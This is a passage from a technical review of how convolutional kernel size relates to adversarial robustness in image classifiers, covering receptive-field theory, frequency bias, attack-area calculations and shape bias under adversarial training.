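Doubling the kernel size doubles the effective receptive field, while doubling the depth enlarges it by only about 41%. The theoretical receptive field grows in proportion to depth, so the effective field covers a smaller fraction of it as the network gets deeper.

The table applies the formula to single large kernels and to stacks of 3×3 layers, all with stride 1.

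| Single kernel | Its spread, in pixels | 3×3 layers with the same theoretical field | Spread of that stack | 3×3 layers needed for the same spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 1.4 | 2 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 7×7 | 2.0 | 3 | 1.4 | 6 |
| 13×13 | 3.7 | 6 | 2.0 | 21 |
| 31×31 | 8.9 | 15 | 3.2 | 120 |

A 31×31 layer has an effective receptive field almost three times as wide as that of fifteen stacked 3×3 layers, even though their theoretical receptive fields are the same size. Ding and colleagues used this result to explain why very deep networks of small kernels still lag behind large-kernel ones. They compared ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 with two versions of RepLKNet on 50 ImageNet images enlarged to 1024×1024 pixels. The extra layers of ResNet-152 barely enlarged the effective receptive field, while larger kernels enlarged it with little extra compute.

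The formula is exact only for simple networks. Luo and colleagues extended it to random weights, and to ReLU by assuming that the gradients are independent of the weights. In their randomly initialised 3×3 networks, the effective field grew in proportion to depth to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. Shortcut connections make the effective field smaller, and training makes it larger. In a ResNet for labelling street scenes, the effective field grew from about 100 to 150 pixels during training, compared with a theoretical field of 505 pixels.

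#### Does a larger effective field bring robustness?

The formula describes where a unit's influence comes from and does not cover attacks. It supports larger kernels only if a small effective field limits the network. That limit may disappear quickly, since *Scaling Up Your Kernels* considers nine 13×13 blocks sufficient. By the formula, nine such layers have a spread of 11 cells, on a feature map only 14 cells wide for a standard ImageNet image.

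Even clean accuracy is only loosely linked to the size of a network's effective receptive field. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) measured this field in convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet. Accuracy did not follow field size, and among the ResNets the field stopped growing beyond a certain depth.

The RobArch experiments fit the receptive-field argument poorly. A 3×3 kernel with a dilation factor of 3 has a spread of 2.4 cells, larger than the 2.0 of a full 7×7 kernel, yet dilation lowered ResNet-50's robust accuracy. The formula also doesn't explain why 7×7 kernels helped ResNet-50 and hurt RobArch-M. RobArch-M's greater capacity before the kernels grew is probably a better explanation than its wider receptive field, which would have left it less room to gain. Its theoretical field is almost twice as wide as ResNet-50's, but the effective spreads differ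 little, at about 60 pixels for RobArch-M and 51 for ResNet-50, if each layer's steps are scaled by its stride and the shortcuts are ignored.

### Small kernels and high frequencies

A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. Attacks on normally trained convolutional networks tend to have a lot of energy in the high-frequency waves, which change from one pixel to the next. One theory attributes this to small kernels, which would make larger kernels a partial remedy. The theory builds on a theorem about much simpler networks.

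#### Full-width kernels in linear networks

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, asked which classifier gradient descent finds when many fit the training data equally well. Their networks have no activation functions, so a network of any depth computes a weighted sum ⟨β, x⟩ of its D input values. The first L − 1 of a network's L layers are circular convolutions with kernels as wide as the input, and the last is fully connected. The data have two classes that a weighted sum can separate perfectly, and the loss is exponential.

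Under further assumptions about convergence, the direction of β approaches a solution of

min over β of ‖β̂‖₂⸝L subject to yₙ⟨β, xₙ⟩ ≥ 1 for every training example n

where β̂ is the Fourier transform of β and yₙ is the label, +1 or −1. The norm ‖·‖₂⸝L is small when few Fourier coefficients are large. For L greater than 2, the theorem guarantees only a stationary point of this problem. A fully connected linear network instead approaches the solution with the smallest ordinary length ‖β‖₂, whatever its depth.

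The difference arises because convolution multiplies signals frequency by frequency, so the strength of frequency d in β is the product of its strengths in all L layers. On separable data, gradient descent tends towards a small sum of squared weights. For a fixed product, the sum of L squares is smallest when every factor has the same magnitude, here |β̂[d]|^(1/L), so frequency d adds at least L·|β̂[d]|^(2/L) to the sum. In a two-layer network, one frequency of strength 1 adds 2, while two frequencies of strength 0.71 add 2.8 in total, although their combined energy is the same. Gradient descent therefore tends to find networks that rely on few frequencies.

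This preference gives robustness against an unusual attacker, whose budget limits each Fourier coefficient of the perturbation to ε. Such an attacker can shift ⟨β, x⟩ by at most ε times the sum of the magnitudes in β̂, and a two-layer convolutional network minimises that sum. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) concludes that linear convolutional networks are already maximally robust to such perturbations. The usual ℓ∞ budget instead limits each pixel to ε. The largest shift is then ε times the sum of the absolute values in β, which the network does not minimise.

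#### From full-width to local kernels

The theorem predicts a preference for few frequencies, but not which ones. Gunasekar and colleagues left kernels narrower than the input to future work. In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) argued that narrow kernels shift the preference towards high frequencies, and that adversarial perturbations therefore tend towards high frequencies too.

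Their argument rests on the Fourier uncertainty principle, by which a signal confined to a few positions can't also be confined to a few frequencies. For example, a one-dimensional kernel with weights ¼, ½, ¼ removes a wave that repeats every two pixels but only halves one that repeats every four. The weights ½, 0, ½ remove the four-pixel wave but pass the two-pixel wave at full strength. No three weights can remove both waves and still pass the slowly varying part of a signal, but five weights can.

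Ortega Caro and colleagues proved the claim for linear networks using an inequality. It sets a minimum for the sum of the share of a filter outside a given window and the share of its spectrum outside a given low-frequency band. Confining the filter to the window reduces the first share, so the minimum for the second rises. They then extended the result from one filter to a stack of filters.

The proof establishes less than the theorem claims. The inequality limits how far a small kernel can concentrate on low frequencies, but it doesn't force a large kernel to do so, since a 31×31 kernel can hold a high-frequency checkerboard. The extension to several layers also wrongly assumes that the combined filter's low-frequency share is at most the product of the layers' shares. A 1×1 filter has the same strength at every frequency, so if the low-frequency band covers half the frequencies, the filter's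 share is √½, or about 0.71. Two such filters combined still have a share of 0.71, above the supposed limit of 0.5. The product bound holds for the norms themselves but not for the normalised shares.

The theorem also covers only the convolutional filters, and the fully connected layer after them can reverse their preference. Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021), in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, worked out the preference of the whole two-layer network, again without activation functions. They calculated the smallest total squared weight that can produce a given β at kernel size K, where K = D is full width:

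- **K = D:** the cost is 2‖β̂‖₁, which favours few frequencies, as Gunasekar and colleagues had found.
- **K = 1:** the cost is 2√D·‖β‖₂, which favours no frequency over another.
- **K = 2:** frequency d contributes |β̂[d]|² / (1 + α·cos(2πd/D)) to the squared cost, up to a constant, with α chosen between −1 and 1 to make the total as small as possible.

A positive α favors low frequencies and a negative α favors high ones, so a network with K = 2 can be biased toward either. They cite a related result for a single training example, in which the data determine whether the filter passes low or high frequencies. The smallest kernel, K = 1, has no frequency bias. The theory therefore supports the claim that smaller kernels produce a stronger high-frequency bias only for particular data.

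Jagadeesan and colleagues also found that, with one input channel, adding output channels doesn't change the minimum weight norm needed to represent a function, whatever the kernel size. In this simple setting, adding weights through larger kernels changes which functions the network is biased toward, but adding them through more output channels does not.

#### Experiments on trained networks

The experimental evidence for the frequency bias is better than the proof. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR-10, with one or three hidden layers and with or without activation functions. They attacked each network with 1,000 steps of PGD at 8/255 and computed the spectrum of each perturbation. Perturbations against networks with local kernels had more high-frequency energy than those against networks with full-width kernels. The effect was much weaker in networks with local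 windows but separate weights at each position, so it depends on weight sharing as well as locality.

They also varied the kernel size between 3×3 and 32×32 in linear networks trained on greyscale CIFAR-10. The high-frequency share of the learned weights β fell as the kernels grew, and the differences were larger in the deeper networks. This sweep measured the weights, whereas the evidence on perturbations comes mainly from comparing local with full-width kernels. The spectra of the weights and perturbations were only loosely related, with rank correlations from 0.24 to 0.50 across the networks.

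In another experiment, they hid a faint class-specific signal in one frequency band of every CIFAR-10 training and test image and recorded which networks learned to use it. The table gives test accuracy for linear networks with three hidden layers.

| Network | Low-frequency signal | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local convolution | 100.0% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Full-width convolution | 100.0% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
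| Local windows, weights not shared | 100.0% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Fully connected | 100.0% | 46.4% | 41.2% |

Linear networks of this kind reach about 41% without a hidden signal, so the full-width and fully connected networks made almost no use of the high-frequency signal. The signal strength differed between bands, so only comparisons within a column are fair. Within each column, local convolution is much better at exploiting faint, fine-grained cues. An attacker can exploit the same sensitivity.

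*Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024), the peer-reviewed version, extends the tests to five datasets. It measures the half-power frequency, below which half of a spectrum's energy lies. This frequency was higher in networks with local kernels than in those with full-width kernels on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of house-number photographs. The results differed on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, whose simple greyscale images contain little useful high-frequency information. The bias thus needs both a local kernel and data in which high frequencies are useful.

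Ortega Caro and colleagues say that larger kernels reduce the high-frequency bias "but not the overall susceptibility to attacks." In the 2020 paper, PGD at 8/255 succeeded on 100% of images for every convolutional network, whether its kernels were local or full-width.

#### After adversarial training

All these networks were trained normally. The theorems do not transfer to adversarial training because they assume that the training loss goes to zero. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet usually leaves many training examples misclassified under attack, especially in small networks. The theorems also assume linear networks with a single output.

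The empirical part might transfer in a weaker form, but adversarial training seems to remove much of the bias by itself. Ortega Caro and colleagues cite earlier work by Yin and colleagues, who found that perturbations against adversarially trained networks have lower frequencies than those against normally trained ones. *Understanding Robustness and Generalization of Artificial Neural Networks Through Fourier Masks* calls it a commonly accepted hypothesis that adversarially trained models need low-frequency features. The likely reason is that fine detail in photographs is faint, so an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can overwrite much of it and training stops rewarding its use. In effect, CIFAR-10 becomes more like MNIST, where the bias did not appear.

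On this reading, the frequency argument predicts that large kernels help mainly normally trained networks, and only under small perturbation budgets. This matches the ResNet-20 results, where larger kernels helped the normally trained networks greatly at 1/255 and the adversarially trained ones very little at 8/255. RepLKNet also tolerates high-frequency noise better than its 3×3 version, which fits the argument. Nobody appears to have measured how the spectrum of perturbations varies with kernel size in adversarially trained networks. The ResNet-20s would suit this test because they were trained both ways at four kernel sizes.

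### Attack area and a one-filter calculation

Peng and colleagues offered no derivation for their hypothesis that a larger receptive field gives the attacker a larger "attack area". Its simplest version needs only one filter. The calculation that follows is original to this reference, not taken from a published paper. It extends the earlier argument about large first-layer filters by adding a signal to the attack and the noise. Take a k×k filter whose k² weights all equal 1/k, so that its ℓ2 norm is 1 at every kernel size. Three kinds of input produce these responses:

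- A constant signal of strength s gives k² · s/k = **s·k**.
- An ℓ∞ attacker who shifts every pixel by ε in the same direction changes the response by k² · ε/k = **ε·k**.
- Independent random noise with standard deviation σ at each pixel gives a response with standard deviation √(k² · σ²/k²) = **σ**.

With a signal of 16 brightness steps, and an attack budget and noise level of 8 steps each, the responses are as follows.

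| k | Signal | Attack | Noise | Attack ÷ signal | Noise ÷ signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48 | 24 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 112 | 56 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 13 | 208 | 104 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 31 | 496 | 248 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

Larger kernels average out random noise but leave the ratio of attack to signal unchanged. Rescaling the weights multiplies the responses to signal, noise and attack by the same factor, so the ratios don't depend on how the weights are normalized. Suppose no pixel of the signal exceeds s in absolute value and the attacker can change each pixel by up to ε. A filter with weights w then responds to the signal with at most s·Σ|wᵢ|, while the attacker can shift the response by ε·Σ|wᵢ|, so the ratio of attack to signal is at least ε/s whatever the filter's size or weights.

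A larger kernel can still help under attack because the signal must overcome noise as well as the attack. For the response to stay two standard deviations above zero, the signal s must satisfy s·k − ε·k ≥ 2σ, or s ≥ ε + 2σ/k. The next table gives the weakest signal that meets this condition, in brightness steps, again with σ = 8.

| k | No attack | ε = 1/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 13.3 |
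| 7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 10.3 |
| 13 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 9.2 |
| 31 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 8.5 |

Going from 3×3 to 7×7 lowers the threshold by 57% without an attack, by 48% at 1/255 and by 23% at 8/255. Kernels larger than 7×7 help little more at 8/255, because the threshold cannot fall below ε. The ResNet-20 experiments show the same pattern. Nothing in normal training pushes the network to discard signals between 2.3/255 and 8/255, which an attacker at 8/255 can reverse completely, so a large kernel alone gives no protection at that budget.

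The numbers depend on an arbitrary noise level, and a real network combines thousands of learned filters. Noise in photographs, such as background clutter, is also similar at neighbouring pixels, so averaging removes it more slowly than in the model. Because of these simplifications, the model probably overestimates the benefit of large kernels.

#### When a larger field does help the attacker

Peng and colleagues are right that, in absolute terms, the attacker's influence on a filter grows with k. This growth becomes a disadvantage when the signal doesn't fill the window. If a uniform 7×7 filter is applied to a feature only three pixels wide, the signal comes from 9 pixels and the attack from 49, so the ratio of attack to signal is 5.4 times worse than if the feature filled the window. Training can avoid this by setting the outer weights close to zero, but those weights are then wasted.

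The calculation doesn't explain the dilation results. A dilated 3×3 filter reads nine values, like an ordinary one, so a single layer gives the attacker no additional pixels. For a signal that covers the window, the attack ratio is also the same. This agrees with the results for Peng and colleagues' dilated networks, which kept a nearly constant share of their clean accuracy under attack.

For the network as a whole, the attack area hardly depends on kernel size, because the attacker can already change every pixel and a classifier combines information from the entire image. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard architectures at random initialisation, the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient grows with the square root of the number of input values. To a first approximation, the most an ℓ∞ attacker can change the loss is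 ε times that norm. A single k×k filter has k² inputs, so the square root is k, which agrees with the one-filter result. The network's inputs are the pixel values of the image, and their number does not change with k. Training alters the gradients, so the proof doesn't settle what happens in a trained network.

An experiment on another task points against Peng and colleagues' hypothesis. *Towards Robust Rain Removal Against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes tests of a network that removes rain streaks from photographs, using parallel convolutions with dilation factors of 1, 2 and 3. Under attack, the full network's output scored 0.338 for similarity to the rain-free image, where 1 is a perfect match. The score fell to 0.272 without the most dilated path and to 0.265 with only the undilated path. Without an attack, scores stayed between 0.892 and 0.897. Removing a path probably also removes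 its weights, so reduced capacity may explain some of the loss. Image restoration may also differ from classification.

Attack area matters much more for patch attacks, in which the attacker can change one small region of the image without limit. The patch can't affect a unit whose receptive field doesn't overlap it. For example, if a network's units have 17-pixel receptive fields spaced 8 pixels apart over a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel-wide patch can affect at most 6 positions in each direction, or 36 of 676 units. If every unit's receptive field covered the whole image, the patch could affect all of them.

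*PatchGuard* (2020) uses this to build a provable defence from networks with small receptive fields. One such network, BagNet, replaces many of ResNet-50's 3×3 kernels with 1×1 kernels. With a receptive field of 17×17 pixels, it roughly matches AlexNet's top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. *PatchCURE* (2023) adjusts the receptive field size to trade provable robustness against accuracy and compute. Under an ℓ∞ budget, however, the attacker can affect every unit, so this case for small kernels does not apply.

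### Theory from 2025 and 2026

The 2024 paper by Caro and colleagues appears to be the most recent theory relating kernel size to robust accuracy. The nearest later work concerns the adversarial generalisation gap, the difference between a network's performance under attack on training images and on new ones. *Concave Certificates* (2026) found that this gap did not grow sharply with depth and width, although traditional bounds grow heavily with network size. Its experiments used 1,000 MNIST images, a small convolutional network and single-step attacks. They varied depth, width and the number of input values, but not the size of the kernels. Varying kernel size would test whether the extra weights in large standard kernels widen the gap, which matters because robust overfitting is one proposed reason that 7×7 and 9×9 kernels gained so little on CIFAR-10.

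## Shape bias in large-kernel and adversarially trained networks

Larger kernels probably make normally trained networks rely more on shape than they otherwise would, possibly because a wide window can take in part of an object's outline while a narrow one covers only a patch of its surface. Relying on shape instead of texture could make a network harder to fool, because small pixel changes disturb a fine texture more easily than an outline. But adversarial training also increases reliance on shape, and networks that reach a high reliance on shape by other means are not reliably harder to attack.

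### The cue-conflict test

The standard measure of shape reliance comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, to make images whose shape and texture belong to different classes. One shows the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. For this image, a normally trained ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and its next two guesses were a lemur and a black swan.

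The test set has 1,280 of these images in 16 everyday categories, such as bear, clock and truck. Geirhos and colleagues built it from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 texture images, and mapped each network's thousand ImageNet classes onto the 16 categories. The score counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

A network that picks the shape's category on 200 images, the texture's category on 600 and some other category on 480 has a shape bias of 200/800, or 0.25. The 480 other answers don't count, so two networks with the same score can differ greatly in how often they recognise either cue. People chose the shape in 95.9% of the decisions that counted, and the ResNet-50 did so in 22.1%.

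The score also depends on how the images are made. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that ResNet-50's preference for texture grew linearly as the conflicting texture was gradually restored to backgrounds that had been turned white. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) reports that shape bias rose in every model tested as the background texture became less salient. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives examples in which style transfer separates shape and texture poorly. A score of 0.22 is therefore not a fixed property of ResNet-50, but comparisons between networks on the same images are still informative.

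Small differences between single networks may also be noise. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) tracked shape bias in 15 copies of an Inception network, using a different test that set shape against colour. The bias of a single copy fluctuated by up to three standard deviations during training.

### Kernel size and shape bias

The original cue-conflict results hint at a link between kernel size and shape bias. Of the four networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested, AlexNet, which starts with 11×11 kernels, had the highest shape bias (42.9%), and VGG-16, which has only 3×3 kernels, had the lowest (17.2%). GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, which start with 7×7 kernels, fell in between. This is very weak evidence, because the networks also differ in depth, accuracy and many other respects.

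When Ding and colleagues introduced RepLKNet, they compared the shape bias of RepLKNet-31B, a version with 3×3 kernels, ResNet-152 and Swin-B. RepLKNet-31B had a higher shape bias than Swin-B and a much higher one than the two small-kernel networks, which were very close to each other. They plotted the scores without giving numbers. They explain the results by saying that shape bias depends on the effective receptive field. This would also account for the high shape bias of vision transformers with global attention and the low shape bias of a Swin trained on ordinary ImageNet, which attends only within local windows.

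Network size can't explain much of the gap between the two RepLKNets, since the large-kernel version has only about a tenth more weights. Training might explain some of it. Ding and colleagues trained their kernel-size series for 120 epochs and RepLKNet-31B for 300, with a higher rate of stochastic depth, which skips random blocks during training. They don't state which schedule they used for the 3×3 network in the shape test. The training recipe matters because augmentation alone can change shape bias. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that colour distortion, noise and blur substantially reduced texture bias, while random cropping increased it. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) cites evidence that augmentation affects shape bias much more than network type does.

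*Large Separable Kernel Attention* (2023) provides a better test of how shape bias changes with kernel size, because it compares small convolutional networks of one design at several kernel sizes. The method feeds a network pairs of cue-conflict images that share either a shape or a texture, then estimates from the responses how many neurons in the last stage encode each cue. As the kernels grew, more neurons encoded shape and fewer encoded texture. This supports a causal effect of kernel size on the network's internal features, but not necessarily on its decisions, since a network can encode shape and still classify by texture.

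In later networks, shape bias doesn't simply rise with kernel size. *Scaling Up Your Kernels* compares RepLKNet-L with its successor, UniRepLKNet-L, both trained on the larger ImageNet-22K. UniRepLKNet-L made 20% more decisions by shape, although its largest kernels are 13×13 and RepLKNet-L's are 31×31. This suggests that the choice between 13×13 and 31×31 kernels matters less than the rest of the design, but it doesn't show that smaller kernels are better, because the two designs differ in other ways.

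#### What small receptive fields prevent

An experiment by Geirhos and colleagues also shows when a small receptive field becomes a hard limit on accuracy. They built Stylized-ImageNet by replacing the texture of every ImageNet picture with the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicts the class. They trained a ResNet-50 and three BagNets, which are ResNet-50 variants that use many 1×1 kernels to keep the receptive field small. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five most likely predictions.

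| Network | Receptive field | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9×9 | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 17×17 | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 33×33 | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Not restricted | 92.9% | 79.0% |

A network that uses only small patches can do well on ordinary ImageNet but not on images without useful texture. Small kernels don't stop a deep network from using shape, though. ResNet-50 has 3×3 kernels in its body, and training it on Stylized-ImageNet raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%. On ordinary photographs, small kernels seem to make a network less likely to use shape.

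### Adversarial training and shape bias

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared normally and adversarially trained ResNet-18s. They damaged either texture or shape in the test images, rather than using cue-conflict images, and measured how much accuracy remained. On Tiny-ImageNet and Caltech-256, a set of about 30,000 photographs, they repainted the test images in the style of random paintings and measured accuracy only on images that the network had classified correctly before repainting.

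Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, so Zhang and Zhu included an underfitted network trained on clean images as a control. Its clean accuracy was similar to that of some of the adversarially trained networks. The table shows accuracy under 40-step PGD at 8/255 and on the repainted images.

| Training | Tiny-ImageNet, PGD | Tiny-ImageNet, repainted | Caltech-256, PGD | Caltech-256, repainted |
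|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.01% | 7.25% | 0% | 16.83% |
| Normal, underfitted | 0.01% | 7.16% | 0% | 9.75% |
| PGD at 1/255 | 0.18% | 18.31% | 1.70% | 22.07% |
| PGD at 4/255 | 6.87% | 20.51% | 20.10% | 21.10% |
| PGD at 8/255 | 14.25% | 18.81% | 31.16% | 19.75% |
| FGSM at 4/255 | 0.13% | 20.22% | 15.16% | 21.99% |
| FGSM at 8/255 | 0.01% | 15.07% | 20.02% | 21.23% |

Every adversarially trained network did better on repainted images than both normally trained networks, the ordinary one and an underfitted control. The gain was large on Tiny-ImageNet but only three to five points over the ordinary network on Caltech-256. Adversarial training almost certainly caused the gain, because the architecture was fixed and the underfitted control did no better than the ordinary network.

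Tests that distorted the images in other ways led to the same conclusion. Zhang and Zhu pushed pixel values toward black or white, which removes texture but keeps contours, and the adversarially trained networks lost less accuracy than normally trained ones. When they cut images into a grid of patches and shuffled them, which destroys shape but keeps local texture, the adversarially trained networks usually lost more. With an 8×8 grid, all the networks did similarly badly.

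The clearest measurement on cue-conflict images comes from Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*. They collected 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained, none with extra data. These included a series of adversarially trained networks whose training settings differed only in the attack. The table shows the ℓ∞ networks in this series. Its last column, calculated from the two before it, is the share of clean accuracy that remained under PGD.

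| Training budget | Shape bias | Clean accuracy | PGD at 0.5/255 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original ResNet-50) | 0.21 | 76.15% | 18.39% | 24% |
| 0.5/255 | 0.37 | 73.74% | 65.11% | 88% |
| 1/255 | 0.45 | 72.04% | 66.39% | 92% |
| 2/255 | 0.54 | 69.09% | 65.25% | 94% |
| 4/255 | 0.62 | 63.87% | 61.22% | 96% |
| 8/255 | 0.72 | 54.53% | 52.57% | 96% |

Shape bias rose with every increase in the training budget while nothing else changed, which is good evidence that stronger adversarial training increases shape bias in ResNet-50. ℓ2 training had a similar effect, raising shape bias to 0.69 at the largest budget. *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) had already extended the comparison to other architectures, including transformers.

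Even the largest perturbation budget doesn't bring ResNet-50 to the human level of shape bias. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes another way to make networks rely on shape, which is to train them on a visual diet modelled on human development. *The Shape of Events* (2026) runs the cue-conflict test on nine ResNet-34s, including one trained adversarially, one trained on noisy images and one trained on Stylized-ImageNet. Because the nine networks share an architecture, the test compares training methods fairly but can't show an effect of kernel size.

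Adversarial training may work more by discouraging reliance on texture than by teaching networks to detect whole shapes. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) found that individual hidden neurons in robust networks mostly detected low-level features and were neither strongly shape-biased nor strongly texture-biased. If adversarial training does work this way, a high score on the cue-conflict test doesn't imply that a network has learned to recognise outlines, as large kernels are supposed to allow.

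### Shape bias without adversarial training

The claim that shape bias brings robustness goes back to Geirhos and colleagues, who found that a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet was more robust than one trained on ordinary ImageNet to almost every distortion they tried. They tested noise, contrast changes and filtering, but not adversarial attacks. Since adversarially trained networks capture long-range features, Zhang and Zhu later asked whether networks that capture such features for other reasons might resist adversarial attacks without adversarial training.

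Gavrikov and Keuper's collection provides the most direct evidence, because it includes networks whose shape bias rose for other reasons. They attacked all 48 networks with 40 steps of PGD at 0.5/255, a budget small enough that normally trained networks keep some accuracy.

| Training | Shape bias | Clean accuracy | PGD at 0.5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (original ResNet-50) | 0.21 | 76.15% | 18.39% |
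| Stylized-ImageNet only | 0.81 | 60.18% | 12.33% |
| Augmentation that favours texture | 0.20 | 75.27% | 16.83% |
| Augmentation that favours shape | 0.28 | 76.21% | 25.18% |
| Augmentation that balances the two | 0.26 | 76.89% | 25.99% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 0.52 | 75.80% | 40.40% |
| Noise training | 0.51 | 67.22% | 48.27% |
| NoisyMix | 0.32 | 77.05% | 50.70% |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 0.54 | 69.09% | 65.25% |

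The network trained only on Stylized-ImageNet had the highest shape bias of the networks compared, above the one adversarially trained at 8/255, but it was less robust than the ordinary ResNet-50. Lower clean accuracy doesn't fully explain this, because the Stylized-ImageNet network kept only 20% of its clean accuracy under attack, compared with 24% for the ordinary network. This is a counterexample to the idea that any increase in shape bias makes a network harder to attack.

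The three networks trained with related augmentations give the idea more support. The one that favoured shape was 8.4 points more robust than the one that favoured texture, and its shape bias was 0.08 higher. But the balanced version was slightly more robust than the shape version and had a slightly lower shape bias, so the gain may come from the greater variety of training images. NoisyMix, which combines mixed images with noise, was more robust than noise training alone but had a much lower shape bias.

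Gavrikov and Keuper found no significant rank correlation between shape bias and accuracy under PGD among the networks without adversarial training. Among the adversarially trained ones, robustness rose and then fell as shape bias increased, peaking at a shape bias of about 0.5. They suggest that a balance of shape and texture might work best, but note that the correlation could be spurious because the top networks were all adversarially trained.

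The test budget offers a simpler explanation for the peak. An attack at 0.5/255 is a sixteenth of the largest training budget, and the strongly trained networks lose almost no accuracy to it. Their accuracy under attack is therefore close to their clean accuracy, which falls as the training budget grows. The share of clean accuracy that survived the attack never fell as shape bias rose. A test at 4/255 would probably favour networks trained at higher budgets, and the peak would then appear at a higher shape bias.

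The attack was also not very strong. Its step size was 2/255, four times the budget, so each step pushed most pixel values to the edge of the allowed range, and the attack could not make fine adjustments. Networks trained with heavy augmentation can look robust to weak attacks without being robust, as in the AutoAttack tests by Hesse and colleagues, so the scores for DeepAugment and NoisyMix may be too high. This doesn't affect the conclusion about Stylized-ImageNet, since a stronger attack could only lower its score.

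Shape bias and robustness also varied separately among Zhang and Zhu's adversarially trained networks. On Tiny-ImageNet, the networks trained with FGSM and PGD at 4/255 had nearly the same accuracy on repainted images (20.22% and 20.51%). Under PGD at 8/255, the FGSM-trained network's accuracy was 0.13% and the PGD-trained network's was 6.87%. The FGSM networks had probably suffered catastrophic overfitting, which removed their robustness but left most of their resistance to changes in texture. On Caltech-256, raising the PGD training budget from 1/255 to 8/255 increased robust accuracy from 1.70% to 31.16%, while accuracy on repainted images fell slightly.

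A likely reason for these results is that a network can recognise an object by its outline but still locate that outline from faint, sharp edges, which an attacker can change with a small perturbation. Gavrikov and Keuper measured how much of its accuracy each network kept on images containing only low frequencies. The network trained on Stylized-ImageNet kept 56%, less than the ordinary network's 63%, while the network adversarially trained at 8/255 kept 78%.

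### Does adversarial training make the effect of kernels redundant?

Adversarial training at 8/255 raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 0.21 to 0.72, about two thirds of the way to the human score of 0.96. If large kernels help mainly by increasing reliance on shape, they would help less in a network that adversarial training has already made more reliant on it. This could explain why larger kernels make a clear difference in some normally trained networks but very little in adversarially trained ones.

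The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Ding et al. and *Large Separable Kernel Attention* compared kernel sizes in normally trained networks, while Zhang and Zhu, and Gavrikov and Keuper, compared training methods with the kernels fixed. None of these studies shows how much shape bias a larger kernel adds after adversarial training. The frequency argument also predicts that large kernels help mostly before adversarial training, so the pattern in robust accuracy is consistent with both explanations.

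A small effect could also arise because extra shape bias does little for robustness, as the Stylized-ImageNet result suggests may be the case. Large kernels could then still raise shape bias after adversarial training without making the network harder to attack. Separating this explanation from redundancy takes at least four networks, for example ConvNeXt-Ts with 3×3 and 13×13 kernels, each trained both normally and adversarially at 4/255. If adversarial training makes the kernel's contribution redundant, the larger kernel should raise shape bias clearly under normal training and hardly at all under adversarial training. If shape bias rises under both but AutoAttack accuracy doesn't, the extra shape bias is doing little for robustness.

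Each cue-conflict score takes only 1,280 forward passes, so the test would add almost no computation to the kernel-size sweep that adversarially trained ConvNeXts still lack. Peng and colleagues' three adversarially trained ResNet-50s, with 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 kernels, could give an earlier indication if the trained weights still exist. The number of weights triples from the 3×3 to the 7×7 network, so a rise in shape bias could come from the extra weights rather than the larger kernel. If shape bias stayed the same, however, greater reliance on shape would be unlikely to explain why the 7×7 network was the most robust of the three.
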